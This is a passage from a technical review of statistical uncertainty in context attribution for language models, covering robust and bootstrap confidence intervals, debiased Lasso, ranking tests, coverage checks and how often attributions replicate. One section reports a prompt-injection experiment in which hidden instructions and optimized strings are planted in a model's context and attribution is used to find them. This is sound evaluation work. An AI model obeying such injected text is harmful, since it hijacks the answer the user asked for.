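Each run also needs its own random ablations here. Shared ablations help when testing whether one source's score has changed, but they give the wordings' scores some of the same errors, so the formula would subtract too much. With a hosted model, the researcher should alternate between wordings, because running all of one wording first could make a change in the served model look like an effect of the paraphrase.

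The estimate can be negative when wording has little effect. Researchers averaging over many sources should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make wording seem more important than it is.

Estimates from a few wordings are also imprecise. In the example, the variance of 0.417 has a standard error of about 0.33, assuming normally distributed effects. Ten wordings with two runs each would reduce the standard error to about 0.25 with the same total number of runs.

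## How can a confidence interval be put on an attribution score?

ContextCite might give sentence 7 a score of 3.2 in one run and 3.9 in another run with different ablations. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, such as 2.4 to 4.0. If a tool repeated the whole calculation many times with new ablations, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the target value, which here is the score that unlimited ablations would give.

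The interval applies to one response and one wording of the prompt. A new response or a paraphrased prompt has its own target, which may lie far outside the interval. A narrow interval also does not show that a linear description suits the model. In the earlier example of two documents that state the same fact, enough ablations make the interval around each target weight of 4 arbitrarily narrow, although adding one of the documents always changes the logit by either 8 or 0.

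Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to choices such as how the method perturbs the input, and that studies should report those choices. Both points also apply to confidence intervals, because a ContextCite interval holds only for a particular probability of keeping each source, way of removing text and scale for the response.

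### A robust formula for least squares

Let $x_j$ be the $j$-th ablation vector with a 1 added in front for the intercept, $X$ the matrix with these vectors as rows, and $e_j$ the residual, meaning the measured logit minus the fitted one. The *sandwich* estimate of the variance is

$$\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat w) = (X^\top X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2\, x_j x_j^\top\Big)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

The standard error of each weight is the square root of its diagonal entry in the covariance matrix. The ordinary formula in most software instead estimates this matrix as $\hat\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, which assumes the residuals have the same variance at every ablation.

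That assumption suits measurement noise but not unmodelled interactions, which can leave a much larger remainder for some kinds of ablation than for others. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that the sandwich formula is still correct in large samples when the scatter comes from such non-linearity, while the ordinary formula can give standard errors that are too large or too small by any factor. In the paper's regression on 505 Los Angeles census tracts, the sandwich standard errors ranged from 0.58 to 1.84 times the ordinary ones.

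For a single weight under fair coin flips, the two formulas agree in large samples, because every source is equally informative in every ablation and only the average squared remainder matters. They diverge when the coin is not fair. Suppose a tool keeps each source with probability 0.8, and two documents state the same fact with an effect of 8 logits. The linear fit is worst when both documents are missing, which happens in only 4% of ablations. With 256 ablations, the true standard error of each weight is 0.36, but the ordinary formula gives 0.20, so its 95% interval contains the target only about 72% of the time.

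They can also diverge for the gap between two scores, even with a fair coin. Take the earlier mayor example, where the model needs document C and at least one of A and B, and add seven irrelevant documents. With 256 ablations:

| Gap | Ordinary standard error | Robust standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| C minus A | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The errors in A's and B's scores tend to have the same sign, so they partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, while the errors in A's and C's scores tend to have opposite signs and add up. A tool that compares sources should therefore use the full sandwich matrix, not just its diagonal.

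In small samples, the formula gives standard errors that are too small, because least squares fits the sampled ablations too closely and leaves residuals smaller than the true remainders. With ten sources and 32 ablations, the plain sandwich standard error is about a fifth too small. A common correction, HC2, divides each squared residual by one minus the leverage of its ablation. Buja and colleagues use it in their comparison, and they also warn that sandwich estimates are sensitive to outliers. Older theory required the number of inputs to stay small compared with √n, which would be hard here, since √n is only 16 with 256 ablations. *Inference for Projection Parameters in Linear Regression* (2023) studies what happens when the number of inputs grows with the sample beyond that limit.

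### One interval from start to finish

We can reuse the bridge page example, in which a run of 32 ablations gave sentence 7 a score of 3.19. Only sentences 7 and 12 have any effect, so four ablations would give the exact answer, but a small case makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Sentences present | Number of ablations | Logit | Fitted logit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 10 | 2.5 | 3.34 | −0.84 |
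| 12 only | 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 7 only | 6 | 2 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| neither | 6 | −4 | −2.59 | −1.41 |

In this run, the sandwich formula for sentence 7 simplifies to the sum of the squared residuals divided by $n^2/4 = 256$. After the HC2 correction, the squared residuals add up to 42.3, so the variance is 0.165 and the standard error is 0.41. With 32 ablations and three fitted numbers, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.05. The interval is 3.19 ± 0.83, or 2.4 to 4.0, which contains the true weight of 3.75. Keeping sentence 7 thus multiplies the odds of the response by somewhere between 11 and 56.

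The bootstrap gives a similar interval by resampling. The tool draws 32 of the stored ablations with replacement, each with its logit, refits the regression, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval for each weight is the middle 95% of its refitted values. This needs no new model calls. Buja and colleagues show that the sandwich estimate is a limiting case of this bootstrap, and in their census example the two standard errors differed by less than 6%.

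The resampling has to keep each ablation together with its own logit. A *residual bootstrap* instead shuffles the residuals among the ablations. *Model-free Study of Ordinary Least Squares Linear Regression* (2018) explains that this assumes a correct linear model whose errors all follow the same distribution. It also notes that resampling whole observations can produce equations without a unique solution. For example, a resample of 32 ablations contains only about 20 different ones, too few to determine twenty weights and an intercept, even though the original 32 were enough. The paper's *score bootstrap* avoids refitting by resampling the terms that enter the sandwich formula.

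For short contexts, both methods can overstate the error. Ten sources, for example, have 1,024 possible ablations. If a tool runs 256 different ones, a quarter of the total, the standard error should be about 13% smaller than either method estimates.

### Why Lasso scores need different treatment

Neither recipe carries over directly to ContextCite, because it fits a Lasso. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) describes the standard Lasso as excellent for selecting variables but too biased for conventional inference. In the ten-source example, a penalty strong enough to remove the irrelevant sources shrank a true weight of 2 to a score near 0.8. With a standard error of 0.44, an interval centred on 0.8 would stop at about 1.7, below the true weight.

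Weights near zero cause a subtler failure. Suppose a source has no effect, its unpenalised estimate has a standard error of 0.13, and the Lasso sets anything between −0.26 and 0.26 to zero. New ablations would then give a non-zero score about 5% of the time, with either sign equally likely. If the unpenalised estimate in the actual run is 0.20, the Lasso score is zero. But the bootstrap resamples scatter around 0.20, so about 32% of them give a non-zero score, nearly always positive, which wrongly suggests a small positive effect. More ablations don't help if the penalty shrinks in step with the noise, because chance estimates are then just as likely to fall near the cut-off.

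*Distributional Consistency of Lasso by Perturbation Bootstrap* (2017) reports Chatterjee and Lahiri's proof that the residual bootstrap "fails drastically" when one or more of the true weights are zero, as they are for most sentences on a long page. The paper modifies the bootstrap to fix this. It also cites a bootstrap by Camponovo that resamples whole observations and allows random inputs and unequal error variances, conditions closer to those of ablations. Other fixes change the estimator. According to *Monte Carlo Simulation for Lasso-Type Problems by Estimator Augmentation* (2014), the residual bootstrap works for a fixed number of inputs if small Lasso weights are first set to zero. It also works for the adaptive Lasso, which penalises each weight differently, with more inputs than observations. But that proof requires every non-zero weight to stay above a fixed size, and nothing guarantees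 this for sentences in a prompt.

Ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when the Lasso selects the sources and least squares then refits them on the same ablations, because the Lasso selects sources partly for random errors that make their effects look larger. Even without a Lasso, if a tool examines eight irrelevant sources and reports the one with the score furthest from zero, its 95% interval excludes zero in about a third of runs. With 96 irrelevant sources, the interval excludes zero in 99% of runs.

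*Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013) proves that bootstrap intervals after such a refit are valid if the chance of selecting the wrong set of variables falls exponentially as the sample grows. ContextCite's fixed penalty is far from meeting this condition, since it would keep most of the irrelevant sources in the ten-source example.

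### Selecting on one half and refitting on the other

Splitting the ablations into two halves solves the selection problem. The tool uses the Lasso on one half to select sources, then fits least squares to the other half using only those sources and computes robust intervals. The second half played no part in the selection, so chance errors in the first half can't affect the second fit through the choice of sources.

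In most applications, this also requires the first step to find every relevant input, because missing one would distort the weights of the inputs correlated with it. Independent coin flips remove that requirement because they make a missed source uncorrelated with the selected ones. The weights being estimated for the selected sources stay the same, and the missed source's effect only adds to the remainder. If the Lasso misses a source with a weight of 2 when σ is 1, the standard errors rise by about 40%.

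On a 98-sentence page with σ = 1, suppose the Lasso selects four sentences, including all the relevant ones. With 32 ablations, 16 remain for the refit, and each interval is about ±1.4. With 256, it is about ±0.4. So 32 ablations are enough to distinguish a weight of 4 from zero, but not a weight of 1. Sentences that the Lasso doesn't select using the first half of the ablations get no interval, and it may select different sentences under a different random split.

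### The debiased Lasso

Another approach keeps every source and corrects the Lasso's bias. *De-biasing the Lasso* (2015) gives the general form of the correction, which adds back whatever relationship remains between each input and the residuals. For ordinary regression data, the method has to estimate how the inputs are correlated. With fair coin flips this is known in advance, and the corrected score is simply

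$$\hat b_i = \hat w_i + \frac{4}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(v_{ji}-\tfrac12\Big)e_j$$

where $\hat w_i$ is the Lasso score, $v_{ji}$ is 1 if ablation $j$ keeps source $i$, and $e_j$ is the Lasso residual. If the residuals are still higher on average when source $i$ is present, the Lasso gave it too little credit, and the formula adds the difference.

Bühlmann and van de Geer (2015), in *High-dimensional inference in misspecified linear models*, extend the theory to cases where the linear model is wrong. The corrected estimate is still approximately normally distributed around the best linear fit, provided the variance is calculated with a sandwich-type formula. They insist that the inference account for new draws of the inputs. Those draws are the only source of randomness when the model is deterministic.

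Their results also imply that when inputs are independent, as coin flips are, only inputs that affect the true function can have non-zero weights. So if an interval excludes zero and contains its target, the source affects the response in at least some contexts. The converse does not hold, because a source that helps in half of the contexts and does equal harm in the other half has a weight of zero.

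The theory requires few relevant sources. Their condition is that the number of non-zero weights be small compared with $\sqrt n/\log d$. *De-biasing the Lasso* asks whether the weaker requirement $n/\log d$ is enough for normally distributed inputs. For 98 sentences, these quantities are:

| Ablations | $\sqrt n/\log d$ | $n/\log d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 256 | 3.5 | 56 |

By the stricter condition, 32 ablations are too few even for one or two relevant sentences, and 256 are borderline. The conditions describe behaviour as the number of samples grows and set no exact cut-off, but they give little reason to trust the method with the number of ablations ContextCite usually uses. Another problem is that ContextCite's default penalty can let a model with 98 weights fit the logits from 32 ablations almost perfectly. The residuals are then close to zero, so the formula corrects almost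 nothing and gives an error estimate close to zero.

The tool can also split the ablations here, fitting the Lasso on one half and computing the residuals and the correction on the other. Because the coin flips are known, the corrected score is then right on average, however poor the Lasso fit is and however many sources are relevant. A poor fit only widens the interval, since the standard error is about twice the typical prediction error on unseen ablations, divided by the square root of the number of ablations in the correction half. The tool can then swap the halves and average the two results, which recovers most of the precision lost by splitting.

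Suppose two of the 98 sentences have weights of 4 and 2, and σ = 1. With 32 ablations, the standard error for an irrelevant sentence would be about 0.35 if the Lasso predicted perfectly and 0.87 if it did no better than predicting the average logit. With 256 ablations, it would range from 0.13 to 0.31. In this example, 32 ablations are enough to confirm the larger effect, and 256 are enough to measure both.

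### Stability selection

Stability selection doesn't produce intervals. It repeatedly draws half of the stored ablations at random, runs a Lasso that may select only a few sources, and counts how often each source appears. A source passes if its share of appearances exceeds a threshold $\pi$, such as 90%. If the Lasso selects $q$ sources per half on average, a standard bound limits the expected number of irrelevant sources that pass to

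$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,d}$$

For 98 sentences, $q = 5$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the bound is 0.32. For ten sources and $q = 3$ it is 1.1, which is too large to be useful when the goal is to avoid even one mistake. The bound assumes that the Lasso does at least as well as random guessing and that it is equally likely to select any irrelevant source. Coin-flip ablations satisfy the second assumption for sources with no effect in any context, because nothing distinguishes their columns.

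The number of ablations affects which sentences the method finds more than whether the bound holds. With 32 ablations, each half has 16, which is enough to find a sentence with a weight of 4 but usually not one with a weight of 1. With 256, the method should find both. ContextCite's default penalty would select up to about 16 sentences from a half with 16 ablations, which raises the bound to 3.3, so the tool has to limit the number of selections directly.

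A share of 90% does not mean a 90% probability that the source matters, because all the halves come from the same ablations. A chance resemblance between two sentences' coin flips therefore carries over from one half to the next. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (2009) tested a related method, which keeps the inputs that the Lasso selects across bootstrap resamples. With many inputs, the method selected well when it resampled residuals but not when it resampled whole observations.

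### Bayesian versions of LIME and KernelSHAP

Researchers put uncertainty estimates on explanations of earlier kinds of model before context attribution existed. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) turned LIME and KernelSHAP into Bayesian regressions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. Both assume that the model's output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a normally distributed error, which represents the mismatch between the linear explanation and the model. They start with a prior distribution for the weights, centred on zero, and update it with the measured outputs to get a distribution for each weight. The middle 95% of that distribution is the weight's *credible interval*.

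To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 perturbations and treated scores from 10,000 perturbations as the truth. Across two tabular datasets and several classes of images, the 95% intervals contained the truth 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. The images had 20 regions each, so there were five times as many perturbations as weights. ContextCite has fewer ablations than weights in the 98-sentence example, so intervals there would depend heavily on the prior.

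That prior acts as a penalty that pulls each weight towards zero. In a fit with an intercept and fair coin flips, it shrinks weights by about 4% with 100 ablations and 11% with 32, so with 32 a true weight of 4 would come out near 3.6. The model also assumes that the error has equal spread after the method's weighting, so under uneven sampling it can go wrong in the same way as the ordinary regression formula.

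Slack and colleagues also derive the number of further perturbations a user needs after a pilot run of $S$:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - S$$

Here $s^2$ is the error variance from the pilot, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight that the method gives to a perturbation, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% intervals. With $\bar\pi = 1$, this is the earlier standard-error formula solved for $n$. $W$ is the half-width of the interval, since the derivation sets it equal to 1.96 standard deviations. For $s^2 = 1$, a pilot of 32 ablations and an interval of ±0.2, the formula gives about 350 more ablations.

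The required number of perturbations varied widely, even between images of the same handwritten digit. It ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and reached 20,000 at tighter levels. If prompts vary as much, a fixed number of perturbations will be more than some prompts need and far too few for others, so a pilot run would be worthwhile.

### Intervals for KernelSHAP

Covert and Lee give two ways to estimate KernelSHAP's variance. Their unbiased version has an explicit formula. For the original version, they compute several separate estimates from small batches of $m$ subsets, measure how much these vary, and scale the result to the full sample of $n$:

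$$\text{Cov}(\hat\phi_n) \approx \frac{m}{n}\,\text{Cov}(\hat\phi_m)$$

They use this to compute 95% intervals and to decide when to stop sampling. They stop once the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They also use the same quantities to forecast how many subsets that will take. In their tests, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as sampling went on.

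Goldwasser and Hooker (2023), in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates*, could not get the batch method to work reliably. With 1,000 subsets split into 20 batches, it occasionally gave highly erroneous variances. More batches would steady the variance estimate, but each batch must contain enough subsets to fit all the scores. For ten documents and 100 subsets, five batches of 20 would be about the limit. A standard deviation estimated from five values is uncertain by about a third, even if the scaling rule holds for batches this small.

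They also tried a bootstrap over subsets and a least-squares formula, and the two agreed closely. Only the bootstrap suits context attribution with a fixed response. The least-squares formula measures how much a subset's value varies when the tool fills in the missing inputs with different random data. When a language model scores a fixed response, each subset has only one value, apart from serving noise, so the formula would return a standard error near zero even though the scores still depend on which subsets the tool drew. If the tool draws subsets in complementary pairs, the bootstrap should resample the pairs as units.

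### Many sources at once

If a tool shows ten 95% intervals and their errors are independent, at least one interval will miss its target in about 40% of runs. Simultaneous intervals are made wider so that, in 95% of runs, all of them contain their targets. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error allowance among the sources. This makes each interval 43% wider for ten sources and 77% wider for 98.

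A bootstrap can often do better because it accounts for correlated errors. For each resample, the tool records the largest deviation of any source's score from its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual 1.96 for every source. If the user wants intervals for several statements in a response, the family includes every statement-source pair. ContextCite uses one set of ablations for all statements, so the tool should also use the same resamples for all of them.

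*High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) applies this idea to the debiased Lasso. One of its conditions is that the logarithm of the number of weights be small compared with $n^{1/7}$, where $n$ is the number of ablations. For 98 sentences the logarithm is 4.6, while $n^{1/7}$ is 1.6 for 32 ablations and 2.2 for 256. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may work with far fewer ablations than it suggests, but the proof does not guarantee this for 32 or 256 ablations.

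Users often care more about the order of the sources than about the scores. Comparing a source with every other source gives an interval for its rank. If $a$ of the $d$ sources score significantly higher and $b$ significantly lower, its rank lies between $a + 1$ and $d - b$. Ranking ten sources this way requires 45 comparisons and ranking 98 requires 4,753, and the comparisons need a joint correction. In the ten-source example with weights of 4, 2 and eight zeros, two scores must differ by about 2.3 to be significantly different under a Bonferroni correction with 32 ablations. In a typical run, the second source could then rank anywhere from first to about eighth. With 256 ablations, the required difference falls to 0.6, the first two sources have definite ranks, and each of the others could rank anywhere from third to tenth.

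A test aimed only at the top of the list needs less evidence. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test whether the top-scoring input really has the highest target. Their test allows for the fact that this input came first partly by luck. When the runner-up is the closest rival statistically, it reduces to a simple rule. The top input passes at the 5% level if

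$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}} > 1.96$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors. The procedure then tests the second place against everything below it, and continues until a test fails. All the places confirmed before that point are correct with at least 95% probability. In the ten-source example, a typical run of 32 ablations would confirm the first two places and stop, which is the right result.

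A variant tests whether the top $K$ features are the right ones, regardless of their order. Goldwasser and Hooker checked both procedures on neural networks trained on five tabular datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs for each. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level. Rankings can be fragile. On a credit dataset, the tests at the 5% level could not confirm even the top-ranked feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

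The theory assumes independent, normal and unbiased scores with known variances. KernelSHAP's scores are correlated because they share subsets, but the tests were still slightly conservative in these experiments. Interactions in a prompt could make the tests anti-conservative. In the mayor example, assuming independence understates the standard error of the gap between C and A by almost a fifth, so a tool should compute that standard error from the sandwich matrix or the bootstrap.

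If a user keeps adding ablations until the top source passes, the error rate rises above 5%, because each test is another chance for a false positive. Goldwasser and Hooker offer a sequential test that remains valid however often the user checks the results, but it requires stronger evidence. Even with extra sampling, it failed to establish the order of the top five features in nine of ten combinations of dataset and error level. Their more efficient alternative discards the data for a close pair and samples again, which suits methods that score each source separately. ContextCite and KernelSHAP use every ablation to score every source, so the user would have to start over after each failed test.

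### Checking the coverage

Whether these intervals work at 32 or 256 ablations has to be tested. Trinh and colleagues describe the usual metrics for context attribution as measures of faithfulness, and a method can score well on them even if its intervals are far too narrow. The coverage figures from Slack and colleagues and the error rates from Goldwasser and Hooker are for tabular and image data, usually with between ten and thirty inputs.

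Anyone with access to the model can run the equivalent check on prompts. For contexts of up to about 12 sources, running every ablation (at most 4,096) gives the exact targets. For longer contexts, the result of 10,000 random ablations can serve as the reference value. Those 10,000 ablations can then be split into 312 separate runs of 32, with an interval computed from each, to find the share of intervals that contain the reference value. If the true coverage is 95%, this share will typically be within about 1.2 percentage points of it. The same 10,000 ablations give only 39 runs of 256, so checking larger budgets precisely takes several prompts.

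The reference run has to be much larger than the runs under test. If the reference score came from only 1,024 new ablations, a perfect 95% interval from 256 ablations would appear to have 92% coverage, because the reference has its own error. If the 256 were part of the 1,024, the two errors would be correlated and the apparent coverage would be nearly 98%. With 10,000 ablations in the reference run and 32 in each test run, either effect is negligible.

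Both runs must also estimate the same quantity. Lasso's penalty still shrinks the coefficients when it is fit to 10,000 ablations, so the reference should come from least squares. With a hosted model, the researcher should run the ablations in random order so that a change in the served model does not affect only some of the small runs.

Coverage averaged over all sources can hide serious undercoverage of the relevant ones. Suppose that in the ten-source example the intervals always contain zero for the eight irrelevant sources but contain the true weights of the two relevant ones only 75% of the time. Average coverage is still exactly 95%. The researcher should therefore report coverage separately for large weights, for weights near zero, and for whichever source ranks first in each run. The last figure is the most relevant to users, who mostly look at the top source, and it is also the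 one that selection by luck lowers the most.

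## How often would a reported attribution survive replication?

A researcher who repeats an attribution may get a different score, a different top source, or both. Whether the original result counts as replicated depends on which part must recur and which random steps the researcher repeats.

### Four definitions of survival

From roughly the easiest test to the hardest, a source can:

1. keep its sign, so that it still makes the response more likely (or still makes it less likely);
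2. stay among the top *k* sources;
3. stay first;
4. keep its score to within a stated margin, such as 0.5 logits.

The order isn't strict, because a source that scores far above the others can stay first even if its score changes by several logits, and a source with a steady score can drop from first place when a noisier source scores higher.

A replication can draw new ablations for the same response, sample a new response as well, reword the prompt too, or switch to a different model. In this invented example, three sources have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each run uses 32 ablations. The errors are normal and independent, and each score has a variance of 0.19 from the ablations, as in the ten-source example, plus 0.50 between responses and 0.25 between wordings. The table gives the chance that the leading source passes each test in one new run.

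| What the new run redraws | Positive sign | In the top two | First | Within 0.5 of the old score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablations | >99.9% | >99.9% | 95% | 58% |
| Ablations and response | 99% | 97% | 78% | 33% |
| Ablations, response and wording | 98% | 96% | 74% | 28% |

(The first two rows assume that the true scores for whatever stays fixed are also 2, 1 and 0.)

The sign of the score almost always replicates here, but its value often falls outside the 0.5-logit margin, even when only the ablations change. This is partly because that margin is too strict for runs this noisy. For 95% of replications to pass, the margin would have to be 1.2 logits in the first row and 2.7 in the last. The table omits changes of model because their effect depends entirely on how different the two models are.

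In real data, too, the overall ranking of sources can stay similar while the top sources change. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces which earlier parts of a conversation led an AI agent to take an action. The researchers recomputed the scores without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the model had when it wrote the text. In two tests, the new scores had median rank correlations of 0.68 and 0.64 with the original ones, but the top three sources matched in only 0.0% and 8.3% of turns.

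### Repeats of published scores

The closest thing to a large replication study is the two-month comparison described earlier, in which Chlenski and colleagues recomputed their own leave-one-out scores and got correlations of 0.891 or higher. It tested only the effects of serving and of the served model, because the method involves no random ablations or sampled responses. Nobody appears to have redrawn the ablations, responses and wordings behind published scores in a study of similar size.

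Indirect evidence about redrawn ablations comes from an experiment on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, though results varied by attack.

| Model | Attack | Cases | Injection ranked first | Injection in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instruction | 20 | 90% | 100% |
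| Phi-3-mini | Short string optimized to cause a refusal | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Instruction wrapped in optimized text | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The overall figure of about 95% holds only when the three sets are pooled, and two-thirds of the pooled cases are from Llama-3-8B. The 90% figure is based on 20 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

These results give one ranking per case, but they still put a lower limit on survival. Let $p$ be the chance that ContextCite ranks the injection first in a particular case when it draws new ablations. The single-run success rate estimates the average of $p$ over cases. Among injections that ranked first once, the share that would rank first again is

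$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^2]}{\mathbb{E}[p]} \ge \mathbb{E}[p]$$

because a first success is more common in cases with a high $p$. A single-run rate of 95% therefore implies a survival rate of at least 95% under new ablations, apart from the sampling error in the 95% itself. The argument works only because the researchers knew in advance which source to look for. When a user picks a source because it came first, there is no such guarantee. If two documents repeat the same fact, whichever one ranks first will keep its place in only about half of reruns.

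Injections are also unusually easy to find, because a successful attack takes over the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the successful attacks, which were 22 of 1,000 attempts with the optimized string and 91 of 100 with the wrapped instruction. The misses they describe are mostly cases where the injection had less influence. In one, the injected sentence told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a pool player, and the model did so but drew most of its answer from the article. In another, ContextCite ranked a sentence about a protester's self-immolation first. The model refused to summarise that article even without the attack, so ContextCite may have been right, although the case counts as a miss.

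### When the model changes

Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether the top source stays the same when the model changes, and found that this depends on how much the answer rests on a single sentence. They measured this reliance by "support", the largest push that any passage sentence gives towards the model's own answer. On the third of prompts where the open model Qwen2.5-14B had the highest support, its top passage sentence matched GPT-4o's 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. Chance agreement on the high-support prompts would be 29%, since the passages are short, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would match GPT-4o 63% of the time.

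The pattern held for two open models, each compared with six hosted ones. The top sentence matched on 70% to 86% of high-support prompts and 42% to 53% of the rest. The gap was much smaller when the open model answered "false". By contrast, when the researchers ranked prompts by how sure Qwen was of its answer, the top sentence matched slightly less often on the most confident third (57%) than on the rest (61%). A model can be certain of an answer that several sentences support equally well, in which case a small change in scores can change which sentence ranks first.

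Attributions to smaller sources replicate less well. Removing single words instead of whole segments lowered the median squared correlation between models from 0.451 to 0.168. Open models, whose scores don't vary between reruns, showed the same drop, so it reflects real differences between models.

Some agreement between models is unrelated to the passage's content. The researchers shuffled one model's scores among segments with the same role and position in prompts where the two models had given the same pair of answers. The squared correlation was still 0.175, mainly because removing the question moves every model away from its answer. For passage sentences alone, it was 0.017 with shuffled scores and 0.404 with unshuffled scores. A replication study should therefore exclude the question and instructions from its agreement figures.

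Fine-tuning can change the ranking much more. In the comparison by Trinh and colleagues, rank-biased overlap was 0.34 to 0.56 for contexts of six segments. At their setting of $p = 0.5$, two random orders of six segments would average about 0.33, so the lowest results are close to chance.

If everything below first place were random, an overlap of 0.56 would mean that the two models had the same top segment in about 55% of contexts. An overlap of 0.34 would mean about 19%, compared with 17% by chance alone.

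The paper reports no reruns of the same model, so ablation noise could still explain part of the change for ContextCite, which scored 0.39 to 0.56. Running all 64 ablations of the six segments would have ruled this out. As Trinh and colleagues describe them, the other three methods draw no random ablations.

The fine-tuning was also drastic. Training on the material behind half of the segments raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy without any context from 42.2% to 76.6%. If each model's scores were computed for its own answer, some of the change in ranking would come from differences between the answers. The results therefore don't show how often attributions would survive routine updates.

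A study's result can depend considerably on what it varies between runs. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on tabular data with different random seeds. The order was unstable for 23% of pairs of inputs when the test data stayed the same, and for 37% when each model also had its own split of training and test data.

### Why averages replicate when single attributions do not

Experiments on attribution methods typically average over hundreds or thousands of examples. If the examples have independent errors, each with standard deviation $s$, the average over $N$ examples has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{N}$. In the invented example, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.97 when everything is redrawn, but an average over 1,000 such scores has a standard error of 0.03.

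In five reruns by Chlenski and colleagues, the estimated agreement between each pair of models had a standard deviation of at most 0.007, but the order of many individual segments changed for the GPT models.

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) shows the same contrast in a different task, guessing who wrote a text. In five runs on 1,240 Reddit comments, the model Fable 5.2 had an accuracy between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it gave the same answer all five times for only 32.6% of the comments. It was wrong every time on 784 comments and repeated the same wrong answer on only 94 of them, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that a particular wrong answer would recur.

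Averaging doesn't remove errors that the examples share. In Chlenski and colleagues' reruns, agreement for pairs involving Gemini was up to 0.058 higher than in the published results, because the served model had changed for every prompt at once. Averaging over related items also helps less than averaging over independent ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes a model's behaviour to its synthetic training tasks. Grouping the tasks by the mechanism that generated them raised the stability of one method's scores across seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91, and the gains for three other methods were no larger.

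A published average can therefore support a claim such as "ContextCite predicts ablations better than attention weights do on news articles", but it can't show that sentence 7 would rank first again on a particular page.

### Why top scores tend to fall

The top score in a noisy run is usually too high, because a source is more likely to come first when its error is positive. If five sources all have a target of 2 and a standard error of 0.44, the highest of the five scores will be about 2.5 on average. In a new run, the same source will score 2.0 on average. This drop alone is not evidence that the model has changed.

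Display thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose a tool shows only scores above 1, and a source has a target of 0.5. With 32 ablations, the source appears in about one run in eight, and when it does, its score averages 1.2, more than twice the target.

The size of the expected drop depends on how much of the spread in scores is noise. If the targets on a page are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $V$, and the noise has variance $E$, a source that scored $x$ will on average score

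$$m + \frac{V}{V+E}\,(x-m)$$

in a replication. With $m = 0$ and $V = 1$, a score of 3 falls to about 2.5 when only the ablations are new, and to about 1.5 when the response and wording are new too. On most real pages a few sources have large effects and the rest have almost none. A score far above the noise will then shrink less than this formula predicts, and a score only slightly above the noise will shrink more.

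Lasso biases scores in the opposite direction, but the two biases cancel only by chance. Splitting the ablations between selection and scoring, as described earlier, removes the selection effect but raises the standard error from 0.13 to 0.19 in the ten-source example with 256 ablations.

### Dividing a budget between wordings, responses and ablations

Suppose the goal is a source's average score over the ways users word a question and the responses they receive. A researcher takes $W$ wordings, samples $R$ responses to each, and runs $n$ new ablations for each response. The average of the resulting scores has variance

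$$\text{Var}(\hat\tau_i) = \frac{\sigma_W^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{WR} + \frac{\sigma_A^2(n)}{WR}$$

where $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between wordings, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between responses to the same wording, and $\sigma_A^2(n)$ the variance due to the ablations. For least squares, the last is roughly $4\sigma^2/(n-d-2)$, as before.

With the variances from the invented example, the same 256 ablations can give very different precision.

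| Design | Wording | Responses | Ablations | Total variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 response, 256 ablations | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 1 wording, 8 responses, 32 ablations each | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| 8 wordings, 1 response each, 32 ablations each | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

Running all the ablations on one response almost eliminates the ablation noise but doesn't reduce the other two terms, so even unlimited ablations would leave a variance of 0.75. For a fixed number of responses, using a new wording for each is always at least as good as reusing one, because only the first term changes.

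If the original study and the replication both use eight wordings, the leading source stays first 98% of the time instead of 74%, and its average scores in the two studies are within 0.5 of each other 70% of the time instead of 28%.

Each wording needs its own random ablations. If all wordings share one set of 32, the total variance could be as high as 0.28 instead of 0.12.

With one response per wording, the formula also gives the best number of ablations for each:

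$$n^* = (d+2) + 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{d+2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_R^2}}$$

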